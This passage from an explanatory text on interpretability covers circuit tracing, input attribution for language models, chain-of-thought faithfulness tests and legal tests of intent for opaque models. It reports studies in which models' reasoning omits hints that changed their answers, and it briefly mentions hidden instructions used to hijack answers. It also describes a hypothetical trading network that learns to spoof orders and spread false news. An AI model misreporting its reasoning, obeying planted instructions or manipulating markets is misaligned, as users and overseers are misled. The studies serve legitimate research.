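The replaced value can belong to a neuron, an attention head (one of several units in an attention layer that each move information) or a whole layer. In path patching, it is the value that one component sends to one other component. Some researchers substitute zero or an average rather than a value from a second run. As with the baseline of an attribution, the choice matters because the result depends on what the original is compared with. Comparing "parents" with "parent" can reveal which components handle singular and plural, but not which ones recognise that the word is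 about families, because both words are.

Large models have too many connections to test by hand. The automatic method ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose replacement changes M by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the connections together. It estimates the effect of replacing each connection by multiplying the connection's slope by the difference between its values in the two runs. But a slope can be zero where a larger change would matter, as in the saturated example, so edge attribution patching can miss connections that ACDC would find.

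Researchers use the term "circuit" for the components and connections behind a behaviour, whatever method they use to find them. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit in a small two-layer transformer that continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries the information that B came just before it. At the final B, a second head attends to that position and raises C's score as the next token.

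### Attribution graphs

Few circuits are that simple, and polysemantic neurons make the parts of larger circuits hard to name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret before tracing anything. The method has five steps.

A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is trained to replace the original's MLPs by reproducing their outputs. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active units, so only a few units respond to any one token. The largest version for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active per token. Many units each respond to a single recognisable concept. The paper calls these units features, but they are not input variables.

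The replacement model makes mistakes, so for a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction, called an error node, wherever its output differs from the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where attention moves information from, at their values in the original model. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

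**Calculate the links.** Freezing removes the nonlinear steps between units. The link from unit s to unit t is then simply

link = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the links into a unit add up to its total input. This is the lender's formula again, applied to every unit instead of only the final score.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. An algorithm prunes it to the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20 per cent drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining nodes and group similar ones by hand.

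To check the graph, researchers change the activations of a group in the original model and see whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

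In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas. Units for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group both activate units that promote "Austin". The model also relies partly on a direct association that doesn't depend on Texas, in addition to this two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly changed the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group but hardly changed the Texas group. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

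For the most convincing check, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the units for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

An input ranking for this prompt could correctly put "Dallas" and "capital" at the top, but it could not include "Texas" because that word isn't in the prompt.

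### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement's errors explain part of this. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer research model. Without the corrections, the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original in only 50 per cent of cases. The test was fairly hard because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

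Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from readable sources. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. One sample graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because a single error node excludes the whole path. In another case, the model refused a disguised request to write malware, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

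If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but because attention is frozen, it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The small A B C circuit explains this missing step. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also omit inactive units, although an answer can depend on one of them staying off. For example, Haiku has units for being unable to answer, and units for familiar names suppress them.

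Newer transcoders have improved some of the figures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a total of 360 active units per token, whereas an earlier design gave each layer a fixed number. Over 100 prompts, this raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that matches the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 50 per cent, because the models and prompts were different and the newer test was not designed to exclude easy tokens.

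### Whether the replacement works the same way

A graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same outputs as the original by different steps, like the two XOR programs. The corrections guarantee a perfect match on the traced prompt, so that match isn't evidence that the steps are the same. The corrections also apply only to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, which can't establish that the mechanisms match. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function.

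They reply by citing the interventions, which change the original model. The swap to California is good evidence that the original model represents the state internally and uses that representation. More systematically, one unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit.

But most of the checks are coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of units, try several layers, keep the layer with the largest effect and look at the direction of the change. Some of the internal effects follow automatically from how they intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the model's output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they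 differed considerably more after further layers.

A graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 predicted only some of the effects of suppressing the model's units. The graph has two paths: some units work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit and ending with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the units for the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the two paths are separate, but it was less reliable in showing what happens within them.

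Researchers can also train a replacement twice and compare the results. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using transcoders that each imitate a single layer. In a transcoder with about 32,000 units, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of these also matched single neurons of the original model. With a million units, only about 22,000 had a match. The units that matched neurons also accounted for most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the original. The other units often represented recognisable concepts, but a different random seed produced different units, so they are doubtful evidence of the original model's steps.

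### Several circuits for one behaviour

Tracing the original network directly avoids the problem of an unfaithful replacement, but there may still be more than one answer. Researchers usually want a circuit to be necessary, so that the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient, so that the behaviour survives when everything else takes values from the altered run. If two groups of components can each supply the same information, each is sufficient alone but neither is necessary. Removing one doesn't change the output because the other still supplies the information, as when the first lender's applicant loses the guarantor but keeps the collateral.

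Barez and colleagues name such redundant pathways as one reason why strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve. They say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Removing several components together can reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a requirement, because a mechanism that works in parallel with others can still be worth identifying.

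Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent labellings.

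They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even after interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a large network completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

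These totals overstate the number of genuinely competing explanations. Adding a superfluous neuron to a valid circuit produces another circuit that counts as valid, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves a lot of freedom in labelling the gates. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they are different accounts of how the network computes its answer and the standard test can't distinguish between them.

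The network performs one definite calculation, and a researcher can print every number in it, but there are several ways to describe that calculation more briefly. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several descriptions may be acceptable if each one lets people predict and control the network. For those who want a single answer, they recommend stricter tests that account for the whole network and justify every omission. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, so large models that do many things might be less ambiguous than the network they studied. They accept that their results may not apply to language models, but say that somebody would have to show why the problem disappears.

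### Pointing to the neurons that mattered

According to Bathaee, a deep network spreads its decision-making "across thousands of neurons", so people usually can't identify the ones that mattered. The theory of superposition seems to support this, and it led many researchers to switch from neurons to transcoders. Results from 2026 suggest that they abandoned neurons too early.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) revisited how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They scored every neuron with a method related to gradient × input, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed the others at their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they fixed only those 200, the preference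 almost disappeared. Earlier studies had missed such small circuits partly because they measured the MLP's outputs, which already mix the contributions of its neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question on a version of Llama trained for conversation. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of a set of 50 such questions.

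People can point to neurons that mattered in these tasks, so Bathaee's claim is too strong. The claim is more defensible if pointing to a neuron includes saying what it does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder units when only their strongest activations count, but clearly harder when weaker activations are included. Many neurons are therefore still polysemantic, and the problem seems worst in the early layers. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they chose the 23 by hand. Both of their tasks have short prompts and one-word answers, and the possible intermediate steps are clear in advance. The 200 neurons are also only part of what produced the right verb, because the attention layers, which carry information from the subject to the verb, ran normally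 throughout the test.

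## Finding what drove a language model's answer

The circuits in the previous section came from prompts of a few words with one-word answers, but people often give a language model much more text. A lender might paste in an applicant's bank statements, references and letters, ask whether to approve the loan, and get a paragraph back. The applicant may then want to know which passage in those documents led to a particular sentence in the answer.

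Methods that rank inputs by changing them still work on text, but single words make poor inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" are praise only in combination. Such interactions are common in language, and one score per word can't describe them. Removing words also produces text that nobody would write. A model's output on a page with half its words missing may reveal little about how it handles ordinary pages, just as the records of pregnant men revealed little about real patients.

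The output is also hard to analyze because it is a sequence of tokens, not a number. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one partly at random, and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. If an analyst removes a passage from the prompt and the answer changes, the cause may be the removal or chance.

The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to produce it from the altered prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. If removing a passage lowers the second token's probability to 0.2, the answer's probability falls to 0.09. This method involves no random sampling, but it scores the exact wording, so the probability can fall even when the model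 would have given the same answer in other words.

### Ranking passages with ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this probability to rank the parts of the text that a model was given:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make altered copies of the text, keeping or dropping each source at random with equal probability.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
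4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sources are present, using the lasso to set most coefficients to zero.
5. Rank the sources by their coefficients.

This is close to LIME with an unlimited neighbourhood. To explain one statement in a long answer, the analyst uses the probability of that statement given the text, the question and the part of the answer that precedes it.

In one example, the text had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 altered copies. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that often only a few do, even in long texts. Removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. It would also miss the effect of a fact stated in two sentences, because one of them would always remain. About a quarter of the random copies lack both sentences,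 so they can show that effect.

The evaluation of ContextCite used two small open models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. One test removed the top-ranked sources and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sources. With 32 altered copies of the context, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, including removing one source at a time and ranking sources by the size of their gradients. These tests use the same kind of removal as the method, so they don't show how well the scores describe the model's behaviour on natural text.

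The scores indicate which text led the model to make a claim, and that text may not support the claim. If a model misreads a bank statement and reports a debt that doesn't exist, a search for supporting evidence finds nothing, but ContextCite can identify the line that the model misread. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95 per cent of the time.

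### Why attention weights are not a ranking

Attention weights require no extra runs, but they don't reliably rank parts of the input by their effect on the answer. In each attention head, they are the proportions in which one token takes in information from others. A weight shows only how much information the head takes from a position, not what later layers do with it. Weights are never negative, so a passage that made the answer less likely can have the same weights as one that made it more likely. A position can also hold information about other words, as in the A B C circuit.

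Attention weights differ between heads and layers, so the analyst also has to decide how to combine them. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged them over all heads and layers, the resulting ranking was nearly as good as ContextCite's for Llama-3-8B but quite poor for Phi-3-mini. An analyst who had only the weights couldn't have known whether the ranking was good. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention as a shortcut for predicting the effects of removing sources, which remain the standard.

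### Searching for interactions

Suppose a model scores how positive the film review is, and the score depends on which of two words are visible:

| Words visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

The Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". Both are positive, although either word alone lowers the score. Kang and colleagues describe the score with a coefficient F(T) for every set of words T, including the empty set:

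f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

S is the set of visible words. A coefficient keeps its sign if an even number of the words in T are visible and changes sign otherwise. The coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for the pair. With both words visible, the score is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.75 = 3. The pair has by far the largest coefficient, which matches how a person reads the sentence.

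With 100 words there are about 79 million sets of up to five words, too many to estimate each coefficient separately. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) relies on nearly all of the coefficients being close to zero. It blanks out words in patterns that make the coefficients add up in groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. It then shifts the patterns using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. Each shift either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, which helps identify the words in its set. The code lets SPEX identify the set even when small coefficients disturb the group's total. Once SPEX has found some sets, it uses them to separate the large coefficients in groups that contain several.

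For long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random blanking up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each input a single score. For a question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this kind of check is weak, because the annotators marked which sentences were necessary but not how they combine. The annotations also record what a person would need, and a model may get the answer another way.

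GPT-4o mini got a modified trolley problem wrong 92.1 per cent of the time. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the text so that the trolley was heading *away* from them, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version. SHAP's ranking gives less reason to suspect this, because it doesn't show that the words acted together.

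SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, which is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this roughly tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80 per cent of the sets made by leaving out one of its words did too, on average. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX therefore:

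1. blanks out random sets of inputs and runs the language model on each version,
2. trains boosted trees to predict the results,
3. calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees, without running the language model again, and
4. keeps the largest ones, of which about 200 were enough in two of the datasets.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of blanking inputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a lasso with one score per input. SPEX often did worse than the lasso with the same small number of runs. ProxySPEX's trees are less reliable when a large group of inputs interacts strongly but the smaller groups within it do not, and any error in the trees carries over into the explanation. A list of 200 interactions is also much harder to read than a ranking. For a long document, it makes sense to start with ContextCite's 32 runs and search for interactions only if the linear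 model predicts the effects of removals badly.

### Planting a hint

Unlike a credit-scoring formula, a language model can produce its own account of why it gave an answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is another output of the model, so it needs testing like any other explanation. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
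2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

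Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. He asked 498 questions with each of the six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, with a range from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used made little difference, but the type of hint made a large one:

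| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here and 39 per cent in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases, which gave overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. Percentages from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing models. In every version of the test, though, models quite often left out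 something that changed their answer.

Users may see only the final answer, where acknowledgements are much rarer than in the reasoning text. Using a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Did the suggestion matter?

In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether eleven frontier models credit a user's suggestion when, and only when, it affects the answer. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming the information it had relied on. To check whether the suggestion had affected the answer, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four tries without it. It counted as not influential if the model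 didn't follow it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. The other two credited suggestions more often, including ones that had made no difference:

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

When GPT-5.5 credits a suggestion, the odds that the suggestion affected the answer rise by a factor of 55/23, or about 2.4. For GPT-5 mini, the factor is only 1.1, so its acknowledgement provides almost no evidence.

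Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to write this line correctly, using the results of the repeated questions as the right answers. On user suggestions, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for influential and non-influential cases, where guessing scores 0.5) rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they instead trained one model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer.

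The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. After training only on user suggestions, one model got worse at crediting a search tool's results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. After training on four kinds of information, it improved on some kinds it had not seen, but barely on notes in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's written reasoning omits a hint that affected its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't include everything that happens in a network, so the account may merely be incomplete. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing more computation raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per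 cent in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

This is a good objection to calling all such reasoning false. But if a professor's opinion decided the answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, a user who reads that reasoning still gets the wrong idea of why the model answered as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recommends continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but checking it before treating it as an explanation.

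### Asking a model for its weights

Hint tests measure what models mention without being asked about a particular factor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can state how much each factor counts when asked directly. They created decisions for which they knew the right answer but the model couldn't guess it.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights.

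The researchers then collected new choices from the trained models and used regression to infer the weights behind them. The inferred weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing the five attributes. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

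| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the true weights of 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people in a similar task is about 0.80.

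A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance but allows many mistakes in a ranking. If the weights followed a normal distribution, reports with this correlation would put two randomly chosen weights in the right order about 68 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.74, they would do so about 77 per cent of the time.

The practice also helped with 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models chose using their own estimates of what each character would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most promising result for practical use, because nobody sets a deployed model's preferences at random. It is also less certain than the others, because common sense may well shape both the choice of cereal and the stated weights. The practice may therefore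 partly have taught the models to express common sense as numbers.

The design can't show how the models produce accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model a fact about Macbeth's preferences, which it could later recall without observing any decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They tested only choices between options with listed attributes.

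Even a perfect report would list slopes rather than contributions. Macbeth's weight for ceiling height may be 90, but ceiling height contributes nothing to a choice between two flats with equally high ceilings.

### Accurate reports and plausible stories

A later experiment shows that a model can learn to choose well without being able to report its weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on open Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new weights accurately. In a tuned version of that model, the reports improved long after the choices did:

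| Training steps | Choices and target weights | Reports and actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A user who saw only good decisions and confident reports couldn't have told these two stages apart.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that the reports and the choices had a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons for the model, each pair containing one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports can come from the same stored preferences as the choices. But the ranges for the two groups overlapped, so the test can distinguish groups of models but can't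 establish that a single model reports accurately.

Other research gives mixed results on whether models have information about themselves that an observer lacks. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model could infer the setting just as well from the same text, so the first model's report wasn't evidence that it had information an observer lacked.

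Models that haven't been trained to report how much weight they give each attribute are often wrong about which one matters most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B chose between hospitals described by six attributes. Weights inferred from their earlier choices predicted 84.7 and 89.0 per cent of new ones, so the models were fairly consistent. But the attribute a model named as decisive matched the inferred one in only 64.4 and 56.0 per cent of cases. In a related test, the researchers removed or equalised attributes one at a time. When the named and inferred attributes differed, the inferred one more often had the larger effect on the choice.

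Self-reports can therefore be evidence, but their accuracy depends on the model, its training and the kind of question. A lender who asks a model why it advised against a loan gets a hypothesis with little effort. If the explanation cites a missed payment, the lender can test it by deleting the missed payment from the file and asking for the decision several more times. The lender should also test facts that the explanation left out, because most of the frontier models in the suggestion test usually gave explanations that omitted what had changed their answer.

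## Giving a ranking as a reason in law

A lender that has worked out why its model refused a loan may have to give the reasons to the applicant, and perhaps later to a court. Most of the legal rules on this are older than machine learning and rest on the assumption that somebody knows the reasons for a decision. Bathaee argues that many American tests of intent and causation fail when nobody knows why a decision was made.

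### Tests of intent

Many laws apply only to people who meant to do something or had bad reasons for doing it. A program has no intentions, so a court has to look at the people who built or used it. Bathaee groups the legal tests for intent and motive by what the court needs to find out.

Tests of effect intent concern whether somebody meant to cause an unlawful result, such as a manipulated price. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the market while planning to cancel them. His programmer had testified that Coscia wanted programs that worked as decoys. Bathaee imagines a neural network with access to a Twitter account, whose only instruction is to maximise profit. It learns to place and cancel orders, and to repost false news around the time of its trades. The developer never asked for this and can't say what the posts contribute. A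 loose ranking of the inputs might show that a certain kind of post influenced the model's decisions, but not what the developer intended beforehand. Even a perfect explanation couldn't show that, unless the developer had seen it and let the program keep running.

Tests of basis intent concern the reasons behind a decision or an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* ruling, an opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker formed it. Suppose a bank uses a model to value the houses behind a mortgage-backed security, and an investor sues, saying that the model ignored floor area. The bank might be able to produce a ranking that places floor area below the number of bathrooms. That would show that the model used floor area, but not whether it gave floor area too little weight.

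Gatekeeping tests stop a claim at the outset unless there is evidence of intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law with neutral aims that burdens one race more than another is unconstitutional only if there is also discriminatory intent. Bathaee imagines a judge who follows a sentencing program that was trained on biased past sentences and uses the defendant's postcode as a proxy for race. The judge meant no harm, and a ranking with the postcode in third or fourth place wouldn't prove any intent to discriminate. A global ranking also may not describe the defendant's case, since an input such as employment status can decide one defendant's sentence and not affect another's.

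### Tests of causation

Negligence law limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Trading programs have already contributed to "flash crashes", sudden collapses in price that few people could have predicted. Bathaee expects foreseeability to be a worse problem with black-box models, because even their developers can't foresee what they will do. A loose ranking of a model's input variables allows only rough predictions of its behavior.

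Other tests require a link between the unlawful act and the harm. In a fraud case, the investor usually has to show reliance, meaning that the false statement influenced the decision to invest. Suppose a fund's model bought shares in a company that had lied about a research project. If the model gave the research figures no weight, the lie didn't cause the purchase. According to Bathaee, a ranking helps most here because it can show that the model gave the figures some weight. The company can still reply that the figures didn't determine the outcome. To rebut this, the fund needs a saved copy of the model from the day of the purchase, so that an expert can change the inputs and check whether the model would still have bought the shares.

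A saved copy of the model is more useful than the ranking because the expert can replace the false figures with true ones, run the model again and see whether it still buys the shares. This works for any model the expert can run, however opaque it is. For reliance, whether somebody kept a copy and the other side can get access to it therefore matters more than whether the model is a strong or a weak black box.

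To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show that their injury is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. In Bathaee's example, an agency uses a model to allocate drilling rights, and a neighbouring landowner suffers damage. The landowner may struggle to show this link because courts usually consider standing before the landowner has had any chance to have an expert examine the model.

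### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee rejects the two most obvious solutions, minimum transparency standards and strict liability. He thinks that transparency standards could amount to a ban on the most powerful models, which may become more opaque as they improve. The standards would also make regulators choose between designs, and large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every care, and he objects that this works only if the company can foresee the harm and then prevent it or insure against it.

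He proposes instead to adjust the existing tests according to how transparent the model is and how closely people supervise it.

| | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Using a model without understanding it counts as evidence of intent and of whether the harm was foreseeable |
| Less supervision | Looser tests; users answer for carelessness, as employers do when they supervise staff badly | Broad liability; the creator or user bears the risks of opacity |

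Under Bathaee's proposal, a company that used an autonomous black box would have to prove that the decision was justified wherever the law requires a justification. If such a system performed medical procedures or traded in closely connected markets, its creator or user would be liable for any harm. Bathaee admits that this would work like strict liability, so he rejects strict liability only as a general rule.

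His case against transparency standards is weaker than the rest. He assumes that accuracy requires opacity, which Rudin disputes, at least for data in tables. He also treats transparency as a property of a design, although a law can require reasons for each decision and leave the design to the developer. He may also overestimate how much foresight strict liability requires. To buy insurance, a company needs a fair idea of how often its system causes harm and how badly, which it can get from testing without explaining individual errors.

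Another objection is that people are opaque too. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe critics who think a right to an explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions. A loan officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and nobody can rerun the officer's decision with one fact changed. Bathaee, however, contrasts models with witnesses, who can answer questions and leave e-mails behind.

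### The principal reasons for refusing a loan

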